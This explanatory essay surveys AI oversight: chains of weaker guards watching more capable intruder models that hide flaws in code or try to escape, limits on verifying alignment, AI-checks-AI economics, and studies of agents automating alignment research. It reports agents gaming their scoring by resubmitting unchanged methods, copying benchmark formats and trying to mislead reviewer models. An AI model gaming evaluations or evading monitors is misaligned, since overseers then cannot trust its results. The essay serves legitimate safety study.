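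Splitting a large gap into smaller steps can help if the guard would have an advantage over an intruder of equal ability. Suppose this advantage is 400 points, the final intruder is 1,000 points more capable than the first guard, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The formula then gives these results:

| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
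|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 8% |

Smaller steps make each link more reliable, but only up to 91%, the guard's chance of beating an intruder of equal ability. Beyond a certain point, adding links therefore does more harm than good. Engels and colleagues found that a single step seems to be best when the intruder is more likely to win against a guard of equal ability.

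The percentages from these games are poor estimates of how often people would lose control of a real system. The researchers tested single steps and multiplied the results to estimate those for chains, which assumes that the steps are independent. The models were following instructions to deceive or escape, and the flaws they hid in code were often obvious to people. A real overseer can also run more tests, or refuse work that she doesn't understand. The results do suggest that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another, so a developer would have to measure its effect on the task in question.

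### Does every supervisor need another supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that chains like these can never provide a guarantee. His proof starts from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result about halting. According to the theorem, no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never sending money without permission, unless all programs have that property or none do. He extends this to systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions, no method can decide for every such system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

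He then argues that a supervisor able to follow everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI. If that supervisor also rewrites its own code, the same theorem applies to it and to its own supervisor, so a chain of supervisors of any length ends with one that nobody has certified.

This doesn't follow if the checker may reject whatever lacks a certificate. Such a checker doesn't have to give the right answer for every system, which is all that undecidability rules out. Suppose a bank lets an AI change its own code only if the AI first proves that the new version will never send money without permission and will remain subject to the same rule. A small, fixed program like Lean's kernel can check the proof, however capable the AI is. The program doesn't rewrite itself, so the theorem about self-modifying supervisors doesn't apply to it. People still have to trust the program and the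 statement it checks, but they don't need an endless series of more capable supervisors.

The bank has to refuse some safe changes because the AI can't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this drawback when discussing programs that come with proofs, but elsewhere he argues that checkers which reject correct behaviour provide no ground for trust. This overlooks the difference between rejecting a safe change and accepting an unsafe one. A checker that refuses half of all safe changes is wasteful, but if it never passes an unsafe one, people have good reason to trust it when it accepts a change.

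His theorem about practical checkers also assumes that they see only how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A checker that can read the code may learn more. For example, if a program's only instruction is to print 0, the checker can tell without running it that it will never print 1.

The bank's real difficulty is that a large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about its behaviour in the world. Even "without permission" is hard to define precisely when customers give instructions in ordinary language. The theorem does not show that these problems are unsolvable, but until someone solves them, requiring proof would rule out most uses of a general model.

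### More checking and less reliability

Since proofs are rarely available, companies may be tempted to have AI check AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this could backfire. They expect the cost of doing work with AI to fall quickly, and the cost of verifying it to fall much more slowly because people have limited time. A growing share of the work that AI can do cheaply would then be too expensive for people to verify. They argue that using AI to fill this gap "manufactures false confidence" because models can have the same blind spots.

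For example, a consulting firm uses AI to write 1,000 market reports a month, of which 10% are seriously wrong. Its staff can check only 200. They catch 90% of the bad ones, and the firm sells only reports that pass. It then brings in an AI reviewer that checks all 1,000 but catches only 60% of the bad ones. If every good report passes, the results are:

| | Staff check 200 | AI checks 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
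| Share of reports checked | 20% | 100% |
| Reports sold | 182 | 940 |
| Wrong reports sold | 2 | 40 |
| Share of sold reports that are wrong | 1.1% | 4.3% |

A manager who looks only at the share of reports checked would see a huge improvement, although the reports that customers buy have become about four times as likely to be wrong. The firm may still prefer the new system, because it sells five times as many good reports. If customers bear the harm from the mistakes, the firm has even less reason to return to the old system. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which companies profit from unverified work while others carry much of the risk.

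They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. Experts may also train their own replacements by writing down what they know.

An AI reviewer could also do better than the staff. If it caught 95% of the bad reports, it would let through only 5, or about 0.6% of those sold. The firm can estimate how many bad reports get through by having experts recheck a random sample of the reports it sells, as long as it still employs people who can recognise the mistakes.

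### Research on making AI safe

The consulting firm's customers will eventually discover some of its mistakes, but developers may not get the chance to discover the mistakes an AI makes in *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some people hope that models will do more and more of this research, including the work needed to make their successors safe.

Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is the main reason for hope. If the principle holds, models could propose ways to make a very capable model honest, and people would only have to recognise a good one. A few researchers could then supervise far more work than they could do themselves.

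Wentworth objects that research can be plausible enough to pass review and still be wrong. For example, reviewers might approve a way of detecting deception that works on every model they can test but fails on a more capable one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He calls the rest conceptual research. An argument about whether good behaviour in the laboratory is a reason to trust a much more powerful system would probably count as conceptual, but Einstein's theory of relativity would not, because people could test its predictions. Carlsmith suggests using AI to do a huge amount of checkable research first, then using the results to help automate conceptual research safely.

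One objection is that experiments need conceptual thinking too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter describes finding two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures. The commenter thinks one figure rests on a hidden assumption about what the experiment measures. Carlsmith replies that somebody has to think of this explanation, but once an AI has suggested it, people can probably test it.

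The commenter answers that a researcher can usually confirm that a paper is missing something, but not that it is missing nothing, as with bugs in a program. Carlsmith thinks that other sciences have the same problem, and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But he agrees with another commenter that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can judge capabilities research by measures such as revenue, and they can usually recover from a failure.

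### Ten failures that researchers could measure

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested AI agents on different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems that already had benchmarks, including deception, flattery of users, harmful bias, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small open model.

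The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the old score and a perfect one it closed. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, which they combined so that a method had to improve the score on every benchmark to get more than zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also did better in automated audits with conversations of up to five turns. These extra tests matter because the agents had tried many methods and kept those that scored best. When they optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

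The best automated methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. But each human idea got a single attempt, while the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The best of about 150 attempts will also look somewhat better than it is, because luck affects every score.

This research could be checked because people had already decided what counted as success and built ways to measure it, but much of the checking still depended on other models. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, read their code before each experiment, and another reviewed suspicious cases afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents had copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the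 reviewer. The real number could be higher, because a reviewer may miss tricks that it would also fail to recognise in its own work.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for chains of overseers, but the experiment tested only one small step up in capability. The 65% is also probably a little too high, because Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts. The audit tested for only ten failures, so a problem that nobody has thought to measure would not affect the score.

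### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions without a score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

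The agents did all the programming without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they got a similar result.

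The original researchers could check these papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original researchers could have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were so poor that bias is unlikely to explain the result.

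AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. The agents asked for dozens of AI reviews, and none recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests that a model can notice serious research problems that a similar model can't fix. It doesn't show that the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones, because they never saw a good paper from the agents.

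The two studies fit Carlsmith's distinction. Agents did well when they could try a method, see a score and try again, and badly when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. But two papers are a small sample, and both questions came from AI research that people could evaluate. The studies also can't settle the dispute between Leike and Wentworth. The reviewers recognised bad research, as Leike would expect, but they already knew the subject better than the agents did, whereas Wentworth worries about questions that no reviewer has worked out.

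### Combining many results into one decision

Even if every study is sound, somebody has to decide what the studies show about the next model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess its successor. The agents and human researchers gather evidence and estimate the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the new model is deployed and helps to assess the one after it.

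The four researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. People can't safely test how a very capable model behaves when it has the power to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. There may be no reliable way to check conclusions drawn from this evidence before releasing the model.

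AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model it is testing. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully. Human research has errors too, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether human or AI research is more reliable. They argue that errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find, partly because training favours work that human judges approve of.

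Combining the evidence is also difficult because papers can share an untested assumption. Suppose developers start with a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against them. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not working against them. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is fall from 1:1 to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then fall only to 1:2, a probability of about 33%.

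Reading each paper more carefully may not reveal this, because every paper can be correct apart from the assumption they share. Existing debate methods also lack a good way to combine such evidence. To get ten more independent papers, the developers would need studies that rely on different assumptions, methods and models. Running ten copies of the same agent is unlikely to produce them.
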